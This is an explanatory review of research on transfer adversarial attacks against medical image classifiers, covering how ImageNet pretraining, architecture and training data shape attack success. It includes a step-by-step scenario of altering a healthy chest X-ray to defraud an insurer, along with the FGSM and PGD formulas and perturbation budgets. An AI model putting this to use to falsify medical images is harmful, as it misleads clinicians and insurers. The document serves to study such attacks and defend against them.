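# ImageNet pretraining and attacker knowledge in transfer attacks on medical image classifiers

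## How a transfer attack on a medical image classifier works

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal photograph or a photograph of a skin lesion, and outputs a score for one or more diseases. An attacker can make small changes to the pixels that push the score across the decision threshold while the image looks the same to a doctor. Computer scientists call the altered image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. Computing a perturbation directly requires the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, which outsiders seldom have for a clinical product.

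In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on their own model, the surrogate model, and hopes that it also fools the classifier they want to attack, the target model. Transferability is the degree to which perturbations made on one model work on another. It depends on what the two models have in common: their starting weights, their architecture (the layout of the network's layers), their training images, and the public data used to build them.

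### One chest X-ray, from download to submission

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) describe a financial motive for attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. In the United States, a positive chest X-ray often justifies better-paid procedures such as biopsies, CT scans or surgery, and they expect insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation before paying. Suppose an insurer runs a classifier for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and someone at a clinic wants it to report disease in a patient whose lungs are healthy.

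The attacker first trains a surrogate model. They download ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 findings including pneumothorax, and use it to train a standard architecture to tell pneumothorax from "no finding". They then feed the surrogate the patient's X-ray, and it returns, say, a 4% probability of pneumothorax. Because they have the surrogate's weights, they can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise that probability. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, confirm that the surrogate now returns 97%, and submit the altered X-ray to the insurer.

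The attacker can test the altered image only on the surrogate before submitting it. Whether the insurer's classifier also reports disease depends on how similarly the two networks respond to the same pixel changes.

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) reports the main controlled experiments on this question and defines the attack's threat model, the rules the attacker must follow. The attacker can alter images only when the target is already in use, and cannot influence its training. The alterations must be subtle or invisible. The attacker never obtains the target's weights and cannot query it by sending trial images and learning from the outputs. The attack is untargeted, so any misclassification counts as success. With two classes, the only wrong output is the one the clinic wants, but against a classifier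 for 14 diseases, an untargeted attacker could not choose the false diagnosis.

Bortsova and colleagues also assume that the altered image goes straight into the network. This probably favors the attacker, because resizing or compression in a real hospital could weaken such a small perturbation.

### The two attack formulas

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

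$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\, y)\right)$$

- x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and x_adv is the altered image.
- y is the correct label, here "healthy".
- f is the network and θ its weights, so f(x; θ) is the score the network gives the image. In a transfer attack both belong to the surrogate.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. Training lowers it; the attack raises it.
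- ∇ₓL is the gradient, one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction: +1 for a positive gradient, −1 for a negative one.
- ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel.

Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no task, gives a healthy image with predicted disease probability p a loss of −ln(1 − p). The loss is about 0.04 at p = 0.04 and about 3.5 at p = 0.97. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner write the fast gradient sign formula with a minus sign because they treat a targeted attack, in which the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. They add that the method is designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works.

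Bortsova and colleagues rescale pixel intensities to run from −1 (black) to 1 (white) and set ε to 0.02 on that scale. A pixel at gray level 153 of 255 becomes 0.20, and FGSM moves it to 0.22 if its gradient is positive or 0.18 if it is negative. Either shift equals 2.55 gray levels on the 0–255 scale. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.0003 moves as far as one with a gradient of 3. They chose this ε as the largest that still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image they studied, though they could already see the change on chest X-rays.

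Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_x^{\epsilon}\left\{x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\, y)\right)\right\}$$

x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the image after i steps, α is the step size, and clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Bortsova and colleagues use α = 0.01 and 20 steps. The pixel that began at 0.20 might go to 0.21 and then 0.22. If the gradient is still positive at the third step, the pixel reaches 0.23 and clip returns it to 0.22. Changes in the other pixels can then turn the gradient negative, which moves the pixel back to 0.21. After 20 steps, it lies somewhere between 0.18 and 0.22. The extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, but this does not always make the attack more effective against the target. In Bortsova and colleagues' retinal experiments,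 the single-step attack did more damage.

### Starting weights

Training a network means adjusting its weights little by little from some starting values. With random initialization, these values are random numbers, so two developers start from different weights. With ImageNet initialization, the developer starts from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. Such weights are available as public checkpoints, which are files anyone can download. The developer typically replaces the last layer, whose outputs represent everyday objects, with one whose outputs represent diseases, and then fine-tunes the network, which means continuing to train it on medical images.

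Two hospitals that download the same checkpoint start with identical weights in every layer except the new one. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that nearly all of the most successful published medical classifiers came from a small set of ImageNet models. They warned that this lack of variety could make transfer attacks easier, but did not test whether it does.

### Reading an AUC under attack

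Most of the medical results are values of the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.3 and 0.2, the diseased image scores higher in all four possible pairs, so the AUC is 1. A classifier that scored at random would have an AUC near 0.5.

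An attack can push the AUC below 0.5, the value expected from random scores, because it raises the loss for each image's true label. This lowers the scores of diseased images and raises those of healthy ones. If the diseased images in the example above now score 0.4 and 0.1 and the healthy ones 0.8 and 0.3, only one of the four pairs is still in the right order, so the AUC is 0.25. An AUC of 0 means that every healthy image scores higher than every diseased one. These figures apply when every test image, healthy or diseased, is perturbed, but a real attacker might alter only a few.

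A transfer attack depends on the direction in which it changes each pixel. When Bortsova and colleagues perturbed chest X-rays with ε = 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale, the target's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.55 under FGSM and 0.57 under PGD. When they shuffled the same changes to random positions, the AUC stayed at 0.75.

AUC and accuracy can also differ widely. In a transfer attack on a melanoma classifier, Finlayson and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.071 but an accuracy of 37.9%. The attack almost reversed the ranking of melanomas and benign lesions, but the classifier still labeled more than a third of the images correctly. This happens when, for example, a benign lesion's score rises above a melanoma's without crossing the threshold for a positive diagnosis.

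### What the attacker may know

| The attacker has | What it allows | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| The target's exact weights | Computing the perturbation on the target itself, with no surrogate | White-box |
| The public checkpoint from which the target started | Starting the surrogate from the same weights | Black-box |
| The target's architecture | Building the surrogate to the same design | Black-box |
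| The target's training images | Training the surrogate on the same images (data match) | Black-box |
| A similar public dataset | Training the surrogate on other images of the same kind (data mismatch) | Black-box |
| Only the task, such as "pneumothorax on chest X-ray" | Guessing the rest | Black-box |

An attacker can have the knowledge in one row without having the knowledge in another. For example, an employee might have the training images without knowing the architecture. But an attacker who has the checkpoint normally knows the architecture too, since a file of weights fits only the network it came from.

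Here, "black-box" describes any attack in which the attacker lacks the target's weights and cannot query it, which is how Bortsova and colleagues use the word. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "black-box" in its taxonomy of attacks for an adversary with minimal or no knowledge of the model, and calls an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights "gray-box". NIST's black-box adversary may, however, query the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) likewise defines the black-box attacker as someone who can observe only the target's outputs. Two studies that report "black-box" results can therefore assume attackers with quite different knowledge and access.

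### The early medical studies and what they left open

Three papers from 2018 showed that transfer attacks can work on medical images. Finlayson and colleagues built classifiers for diabetic retinopathy on retinal photographs, pneumothorax on chest X-rays and melanoma on skin images. Each was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer architecture, fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. For the black-box test, they crafted PGD perturbations on an independently trained model of the same architecture, using 20 steps and an ε of 0.02. The paper does not give the pixel scale for ε.

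On chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.014 and accuracy from 94.9% to 15.1%. The AUC of the retinal classifier fell from 0.910 to 0.002, and that of the melanoma classifier from 0.858 to 0.071. White-box attacks brought all three AUCs to 0.000, so the attack was only slightly less effective without the target's weights. But the attacker still had the target's architecture, its ImageNet initialization and, it seems, its training images. Shared training images are an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the paper describes a single split into training and test images for each dataset and no separate data for the surrogate.

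Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, used the same X-ray collection and found a much weaker effect. They trained two different architectures, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, from scratch on the same 95,128 images to distinguish "disease" from "non-disease", then attacked each with images crafted on the other. In the standard versions of the networks, transferred PGD images lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.41 for Inception-ResNet-v2 and from 0.77 to 0.49 for NASNet-Large, while white-box PGD lowered both to 0.00. The test set held only 200 images. Their software also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the surrogate, which may have left little margin for fooling a second network, so the study could understate what an attacker using larger perturbations would achieve.

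The skin-lesion results of Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, fit that suspicion. They fine-tuned three architectures from ImageNet weights on half of Dermofit, a library of 1,300 skin images in ten classes, and attacked them with examples from independently trained models. MobileNet, the most compact of the three, classified 80.0% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 21.3% and 33.5% on FGSM examples, depending on the surrogate, and to between 67.2% and 73.1% on examples from DeepFool, a method that pushes an image only towards the nearest decision boundary. All three networks started from ImageNet weights and were trained on the same images, so the study shows that attacks on skin-lesion classifiers transfer between pretrained models, but not whether pretraining contributed.

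Bortsova and colleagues concluded that every earlier medical black-box study had assumed matching training data, and that none had compared transfer between pretrained models with transfer between randomly initialized ones. The three papers support this, with the reservation about Finlayson and colleagues' data. Later work has not always varied the starting weights either. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) use the same threat model, with full access to the surrogate and none to the target. They test seven architectures on four medical datasets, including chest X-rays and skin lesions, but load ImageNet weights into every network and do no medical fine-tuning. Their attack success rate is the share of images that the network misclassifies after the perturbation. A network that has never learned the medical task would misclassify many images without an attack,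 so their rates are weak evidence about working medical classifiers.

The two 2018 chest X-ray results, 0.014 between pretrained models and 0.41 to 0.49 between models trained from scratch, do not establish that ImageNet pretraining caused the difference. Finlayson and colleagues' surrogate also had the target's architecture, while Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' never did, and the two teams used different diagnostic tasks and attack settings. Isolating the effect of the starting weights requires pairs of models that differ in initialization while the architecture, training images and attack stay the same, as in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments.

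## What happens when both models start from ImageNet weights

Bortsova and colleagues trained eight networks for each of three diagnostic tasks. Within a task, they trained all eight on the same images and varied only the architecture and starting weights.

### Datasets and networks

| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Kaggle diabetic retinopathy | ChestX-ray14 | PatchCamelyon |
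| Images in the dataset | 88,702 | 112,120 | 327,680 |
| Images for training and validation in this test | 39,030 | 43,657 | 147,456 |
| Test images | 10,644 | 25,596 | 32,768 |
| What the network decides | Whether diabetic retinopathy is at stage 2 or above | Which of 14 findings are present, or "no finding" | Whether the center of the image contains metastatic cancer |

The retinal photographs from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, are graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. PatchCamelyon consists of small patches from scanned microscope slides of lymph nodes. For chest X-rays, the network scores each label separately, and the AUC is the mean over the labels.

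The researchers set aside part of each dataset for testing and split the rest into two halves, keeping each patient's images together. For the initialization tests, they trained both targets and surrogates on the same half, so the results describe an attacker who has all of the target's training images. That is realistic for a classifier built on a public collection, but much less so for one built on a hospital's private records.

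The two architectures are Inception-v3, which applies filters of several sizes side by side, and DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. Both are convolutional networks, which analyze an image by sliding small filters across it. For each task, the researchers trained four versions of each architecture, two from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. They trained two of each kind so that one could be the target and the other the surrogate, because using the same network for both would be a white-box test.

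They attacked every pair with both FGSM and PGD. Each average for two networks of the same architecture therefore combines four AUC values, one for each combination of the two architectures and two attacks.

### How the researchers chose the perturbation budget

Bortsova and colleagues fixed the perturbation size, ε, before they compared starting weights. They tried six values, from 0.01 to 0.06 on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 1.3 to 7.7 gray levels on the 0–255 scale.

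Larger perturbation budgets usually lowered the AUC more. FGSM with ε = 0.01 lowered the mean AUC across all pairs of architectures to 0.56 on retinal photographs, 0.61 on chest X-rays and 0.70 on pathology images. At 0.02, the values were 0.44, 0.55 and 0.56. At 0.06, they were 0.33, 0.52 and 0.33.

The study's first authors chose ε = 0.02 after comparing original and altered versions of a sample of images side by side. They also calculated the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images are and equals 1 for identical images. Bortsova and colleagues report in their supplement that, at this setting, FGSM images had a mean SSIM of 0.92 for retinal photographs, 0.95 for chest X-rays and 0.99 for pathology. Retinal photographs changed most by this index, but the authors found the changes easiest to see on chest X-rays. They acknowledge that SSIM has no accepted threshold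 for an invisible change, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts, which they did not carry out.

A single budget for all three datasets probably understates what an attacker could do to the pathology classifiers. The authors could hardly see the changes in those images at ε = 0.02, so an attacker might be able to use a larger perturbation. In an attack between two randomly initialized DenseNet-121 networks, PGD lowered the pathology AUC to 0.34 at ε = 0.02 and to 0.11 at ε = 0.04. The mean SSIM at 0.04 was still 0.99, although the authors report that changes to pathology images became noticeable at higher budgets.

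Bortsova and colleagues used shuffled perturbations to check how much damage a change of the same size would do regardless of its pattern. Earlier studies had used standard noise, such as Gaussian noise, for this purpose. The advantage of shuffling is that the control image contains exactly the same amounts of change as the adversarial one, only rearranged.

At ε = 0.02, shuffled perturbations lowered the average retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.85 and did not change the AUC on the other two datasets. At 0.06, shuffled FGSM perturbations lowered the retinal AUC to 0.73, so a good part of the damage at that budget came from degrading the image. The smaller budget therefore gives a cleaner measurement of transfer.

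The researchers ran the budget and noise tests only on randomly initialized networks, so pretrained networks could still be more sensitive to noise of any kind. The main experiment gives some evidence against this. General sensitivity to noise cannot explain why perturbations from pretrained surrogates reduced the pretrained retinal classifiers' average AUC to zero, because perturbations with the same budget from randomly initialized surrogates left it at 0.80.

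### Results for networks of the same architecture

The table gives the target's average AUC at ε = 0.02. A lower value means a stronger attack.

| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
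| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On retinal photographs, the attack between pretrained networks reversed the target's ranking of images almost completely, and even an attacker with the target's own weights could hardly do better. The attack between randomly initialized networks lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, which made the classifier useless, but its ranking was close to random rather than reversed.

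On chest X-rays, the AUC fell by 0.47 when attacks were transferred between pretrained networks and by 0.27 when they were transferred between randomly initialized ones. On pathology images, it fell less between pretrained networks (0.26) than between randomly initialized ones (0.46).

On retinal photographs, Bortsova and colleagues tested two other architectures and found the same near-total failure of pretrained classifiers as Finlayson and colleagues. On chest X-rays, changing only the starting weights shifted the AUC under attack by 0.17, while the results of the two 2018 studies differed by at least 0.4. Starting weights may explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it. The comparison is rough because Finlayson and colleagues' classifier detected one finding and Bortsova and colleagues' detected 14.

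Averages over two architectures and two attacks can hide large differences. The supplement by Bortsova and colleagues gives the AUC for each network. In the last two columns, the first number is for FGSM and the second for PGD.

| Images and architecture | Target's starting weights | No attack | ImageNet surrogate | Random surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.72 |
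| Retina, Inception-v3 | Random | 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.29 / 0.51 |
| Retina, DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Retina, DenseNet-121 | Random | 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| X-ray, Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.49 |
| X-ray, Inception-v3 | Random | 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.41 |
| X-ray, DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
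| X-ray, DenseNet-121 | Random | 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Pathology, Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.71 |
| Pathology, Inception-v3 | Random | 0.84 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Pathology, DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Pathology, DenseNet-121 | Random | 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.37 / 0.34 |

The value of 0.68 for DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays corrects an evident misprint. The original entry is "0.8 (91%)", where the percentage is the share of the clean AUC that remains. The clean AUC is 0.75, and 91% of that is 0.68. Only 0.68 fits the average in the main paper.

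Most of the chest X-ray effect comes from DenseNet-121. Its AUC, averaged over the two attacks, was 0.29 when both networks were pretrained and about 0.55 when both started from random weights. For Inception-v3, the averages were about 0.33 and 0.42.

The apparent effect of pretraining also depends on the attack method. In transfers between randomly initialized Inception-v3 networks on retinal photographs, FGSM lowered the AUC to 0.29, but PGD lowered it only to 0.51. Between pretrained networks, both attacks lowered it to 0.00, a further drop of 0.29 for FGSM and 0.51 for PGD.

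### Is a pretrained target easier to attack?

Comparing two pretrained networks with two randomly initialized ones changes the target and the surrogate together, but a developer deciding whether to use ImageNet weights controls only the target. The mixed pairs, in which only one network is pretrained, help separate the effect of the target's initialization from that of the surrogate's.

Pretrained targets were more robust than randomly initialized targets to attacks from a randomly initialized surrogate. Their average AUC was 0.80 versus 0.44 on retinal photographs, 0.55 versus 0.48 on chest X-rays, and 0.71 versus 0.41 on pathology images. Pretrained targets also had the higher AUC in all 12 single-network comparisons, although the differences on chest X-rays were small.

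Under attacks from a pretrained surrogate, pretrained targets did much worse than randomly initialized ones on retinal photographs (0.00 vs. 0.63) and chest X-rays (0.31 vs. 0.63). On pathology images, the two did almost equally well (0.61 vs. 0.60).

ImageNet weights therefore made the retinal and chest X-ray classifiers vulnerable to surrogates that also started from ImageNet weights, but not to transfer attacks in general. The experiment has no neutral surrogate for measuring each target's vulnerability apart from matching weights, because it used only two kinds of starting weights and every surrogate matches one kind of target.

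One way around this is to average over both surrogates, as if the attacker picked one at random. The AUC is then 0.40 for pretrained targets and 0.54 for randomly initialized ones on retinal photographs, 0.43 and 0.55 on chest X-rays, and 0.66 and 0.50 on pathology images. By this measure, pretraining made targets somewhat more vulnerable in the first two datasets and less vulnerable in the third.

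A developer worried about a capable attacker should look at the stronger of the two surrogates. For a pretrained target, that was the pretrained surrogate in all three datasets, with AUCs of 0.00, 0.31 and 0.61. For a randomly initialized target, it was the randomly initialized surrogate, with AUCs of 0.44, 0.48 and 0.41. Random initialization would have protected the retinal classifier from a complete reversal of its ranking, but an AUC of 0.44 is still far too low for clinical use. Random initialization would also have lowered the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08.

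### Does the attacker gain by matching the target?

An attacker cannot change the target but can choose how to initialize the surrogate. On average, a surrogate initialized the same way as the target did more damage than a mismatched one, for both pretrained and randomly initialized targets and in all three datasets. On retinal photographs, switching from a mismatched to a matching surrogate lowered the AUC of pretrained targets from 0.80 to 0.00 and that of randomly initialized targets from 0.63 to 0.44. Averaged over the two kinds of target, the switch lowered the AUC by about 0.5 on retinal photographs, 0.2 on chest X-rays and 0.15 on pathology images.

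The single-network results allow 24 comparisons between a matching and a mismatched surrogate. The matching surrogate gave the lower AUC in 21 of them, the two tied in one, and the mismatched surrogate gave the lower AUC by 0.01 in the other two. All three exceptions involve Inception-v3. Two of them involve the pretrained pathology classifier, for which the surrogate's starting weights made no real difference.

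Matching also helped when both networks started from random weights, even though Bortsova and colleagues gave each network a different set. Identical starting weights therefore cannot be the only reason matching helps.

An attacker who does not know whether the target started from ImageNet weights has to guess. Based on the average AUC values, a pretrained surrogate produces the lower expected AUC on retinal photographs if the chance that the target is pretrained is above about one in five. The threshold is about two in five on chest X-rays and two in three on pathology images. Finlayson and colleagues found that nearly all of the most successful published medical classifiers came from ImageNet models, so a pretrained surrogate would usually be the better choice. These thresholds assume that the surrogate has the target's architecture and training images, and they come from very few networks.

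### Why the retinal result does not hold everywhere

Bortsova and colleagues found that the effect of ImageNet pretraining on transfer attacks depended on the dataset. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, attacks between pretrained networks were stronger than attacks between randomly initialized ones, for both architectures and both attack methods. This also held, though less strongly, when the target and surrogate had different architectures. In pathology, attacks between networks of the same architecture were stronger when both were randomly initialized, in all four cases.

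The researchers linked the size of the effect to how much pretraining improved the classifier on unaltered images. AUC improved by 0.08 for retinal photographs, 0.03 for chest X-rays and zero for pathology, and the effect on transfer followed the same order. The pattern holds across the three datasets but fits individual networks less well. Pretraining raised Inception-v3's AUC on unaltered images by about 0.01 for both chest X-rays and pathology, yet attacks between pretrained networks were stronger than attacks between randomly initialized ones on the X-rays and weaker on the pathology images. A developer therefore could not safely infer from a small improvement in accuracy that pretraining has left the classifier's vulnerability to transfer attacks unchanged.

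The pathology reversal also disappeared when the researchers trained targets on a tenth as many images and surrogates on images from other patients. Attacks between pretrained pathology networks were then slightly stronger than those between randomly initialized ones, with AUC values of 0.73 and 0.78, respectively.

Each single-network value comes from one target and one surrogate, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, VGG-19, by using them to attack 100 other VGG-19 networks. All 102 networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images. For about 20% of the adversarial examples, whether the attack succeeded depended on which surrogate the attacker used. Such variation could plausibly explain a difference such as the 0.07 for PGD on chest X-rays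 between pretrained and randomly initialized Inception-v3 pairs. It is much less likely to explain the retinal result, where all four differences are at least 0.29.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude that an attack that succeeded in tests between pretrained networks may be much less effective between randomly initialized ones, and vice versa. Their own results may also not hold for other kinds of images.

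### Replications since 2021

Bortsova and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Medical Image Analysis* in June 2021 and released their code and trained networks. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated their initialization comparison on medical images. Related studies cover skin lesions, transformers and non-medical images, but each omits at least one part of the original test.

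The nearest evidence for skin lesions comes from a different attack setting. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) compared Inception-v3 networks that started from ImageNet weights with ones that started from random weights. They trained the networks on 7,000 skin images in seven classes, and also on chest X-rays and on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. But they computed each perturbation with the weights of the network under attack, so there was no separate surrogate. They also used universal perturbations, in which one pattern has to work on most images.

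When Minagi and colleagues built the pattern from everyday ImageNet photographs, it changed the predicted label of about 80% of skin images for the pretrained network. This fooling rate was 50% for the randomly initialized network, even though the pattern was twice as large. The pattern's norm (its overall magnitude) was 4% of an average image's norm for the pretrained network and 8% for the randomly initialized one. On chest X-rays, the fooling rates were about 50% and 22%, again with a pattern twice as large for the randomly initialized network.

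On OCT scans, the pattern fooled the randomly initialized network on 75% of images and the pretrained one on roughly 40% to 60%. The pattern used on the randomly initialized network was again twice as large, so this result does not show which network was more vulnerable. The pretrained skin-lesion network was also more accurate on unaltered images (87.7%) than the one without pretraining (79.2%).

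The skin-lesion result suggests that random initialization weakens one attack that relies on non-medical photographs. It does not cover an attacker who trains a surrogate on skin images and transfers perturbations to a separate target. Nobody seems to have measured whether shared ImageNet weights help that attacker, and the large differences among Bortsova and colleagues' three datasets make guessing unwise.

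The evidence on vision transformers has a similar gap. These networks, which many developers now use in place of convolutional ones, divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Curl and colleagues tested three of them on medical images. When images crafted to attack one transformer were given to another, the second misclassified 91.1% to 93.4% of them. Between different convolutional networks, the share was 72.0% to 82.4%. But all the networks had ImageNet weights and no medical training, so these figures cannot show what pretraining contributes to transfer between working classifiers.

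Two other medical studies compare transformers with convolutional networks and reach opposite conclusions about which are more robust. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that a vision transformer classified unaltered images of skin disease more accurately than ResNet-50 and VGG16, but did worse than both under attack. Training it on adversarial images raised its accuracy on such images from 27.6% to 90.0%. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* found that vision transformers were far more robust than convolutional networks to both white-box and black-box attacks on pathology images. Neither conclusion is about starting weights, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that Bortsova and colleagues' results, which come from convolutional networks, also apply to transformers.

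The closest controlled experiment with transformers concerns deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures (three of them transformers), two pretraining datasets (ImageNet and a face recognition collection) and five sets of training images. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack, whereas Bortsova and colleagues had one pair for each combination of starting weights and architectures. Mamede and colleagues also used a larger budget, 8 gray levels on the 0–255 scale compared with 2.55.

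Mamede and colleagues defined attack success as the share of manipulated images that the target detected before the attack but accepted as authentic after it. They compared model pairs with the same and different pretraining, keeping the architectures and training images fixed. Shared pretraining raised the success rate by 21.25 percentage points under an attack that optimizes the perturbation to survive small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. This is a large effect, since the average success rate over all pairs was only 19.52%. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, shared pretraining also helped, but sharing the exact architecture had the largest effect, at 22.34 points.

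This supports the finding that an attacker gains by matching the target's pretraining, and extends it to a set of networks that includes transformers. It does not show whether a pretrained target is more vulnerable than a randomly initialized one, because every detector in the study was pretrained. Unlike random weights, face-recognition weights already encode features useful for pictures of faces.

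Other non-medical results suggest that pretraining the surrogate does not always help the attacker. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) examines attacks on image-recognition platforms. In object classification, pretrained surrogates caused fewer misclassifications overall but were better at producing a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. The pretrained surrogates were about 5% more accurate, so poor accuracy does not explain why they caused fewer misclassifications. In gender classification, they raised the success rate both from female to male and from male to female. Bortsova and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so it is also unknown how pretraining affects attacks on medical images that aim for one chosen diagnosis.

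## Why a shared starting point makes attacks transfer

Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons why attacks transfer so well between pretrained networks. First, two networks with the same architecture and ImageNet checkpoint begin medical training with the same weights, and they may stay close to those weights because pretrained networks train faster. Second, fine-tuned networks may keep some of the filters for edges, colors and textures that they learned on ImageNet. If so, two pretrained networks may react alike to the same pixel changes even when their weights differ.

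### Transfer between different architectures

Pairs of networks with different architectures help separate these explanations. An Inception-v3 checkpoint cannot be loaded into a DenseNet-121, so a pretrained pair with one of each shares no starting weights, although both networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs. Attacks between such pairs lowered the target's AUC to 0.24 on retinal photographs and 0.50 on chest X-rays, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 when both networks started from random weights. Shared weights therefore cannot be the whole cause. On pathology images, pretraining gave the attacker no advantage across architectures (AUC 0.75 with pretraining, 0.71 without).

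The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the effect survives without shared weights. For a pretrained retinal target, replacing a randomly initialized surrogate with a pretrained one lowered the AUC by 0.80 when the architectures matched and by 0.62 when they differed. On chest X-rays, the reductions were 0.24 and 0.09. Retained features could account for about three quarters of the retinal effect and less than half of the chest X-ray effect. Both shares are uncertain. Changing the architecture also weakens transfer for other reasons, which biases both shares downward. The retinal share could still be too high, because the AUC in the matching pairs had already reached zero and could not fall further.

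### How a perturbation made on one network changes another's loss

Either explanation works only if the two networks respond to the same pixel changes in similar ways. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a measure of this similarity. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels, ĝ the surrogate's gradient for the same image, and δ the perturbation. For a small δ, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

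$$\mathcal{L}_{target}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{target}(x) + \delta \cdot g$$

The product δ · g multiplies the change in each pixel by the target's gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. The attacker does not know g, so they choose the δ that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. Suppose they limit the perturbation's overall length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) to ε. The best choice is then a step of length ε along ĝ, and the target's loss rises by

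$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g}\cdot g}{\lVert\hat{g}\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi$$

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the angle is zero, so the loss rises by ε‖g‖. To first order, a transfer attack achieves a fraction cos φ of that increase. If the cosine is 0, the perturbation has no effect on the target's loss, and if it is negative, it makes the target more confident in the correct answer.

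FGSM limits the change to each pixel instead of the overall length, so δ = ε · sign(ĝ). The formula becomes

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \epsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_i)\,g_i$$

A pixel raises the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and lowers it if the signs are opposite. If the signs agree on pixels that hold 60% of the target's total gradient, the attack achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the increase in loss that a white-box attack would. Shuffled perturbations did so little damage in Bortsova and colleagues' control test because, after shuffling, the signs agree only about half the time and the gains and losses nearly cancel.

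Because an image has so many pixels, an attack can transfer even when the two models' gradients agree only weakly. The retinal photographs measured 512 × 512 pixels with three color values each, or 786,432 numbers. If the target gives a healthy eye a 4% probability of disease, its raw score, before conversion to a probability, is about −3.2, and the attacker has to raise it to 0 to reach 50%. If the gradient of this score had an average magnitude of 0.001 per number, a value chosen only for illustration, a white-box step of 0.02 would raise the score by 786,432 × 0.001 × 0.02, or about 15.7. The attacker needs only a fifth of that increase, so the signs of the attacker's step have to match those of the target's gradient on about 60% of the gradient's total magnitude.

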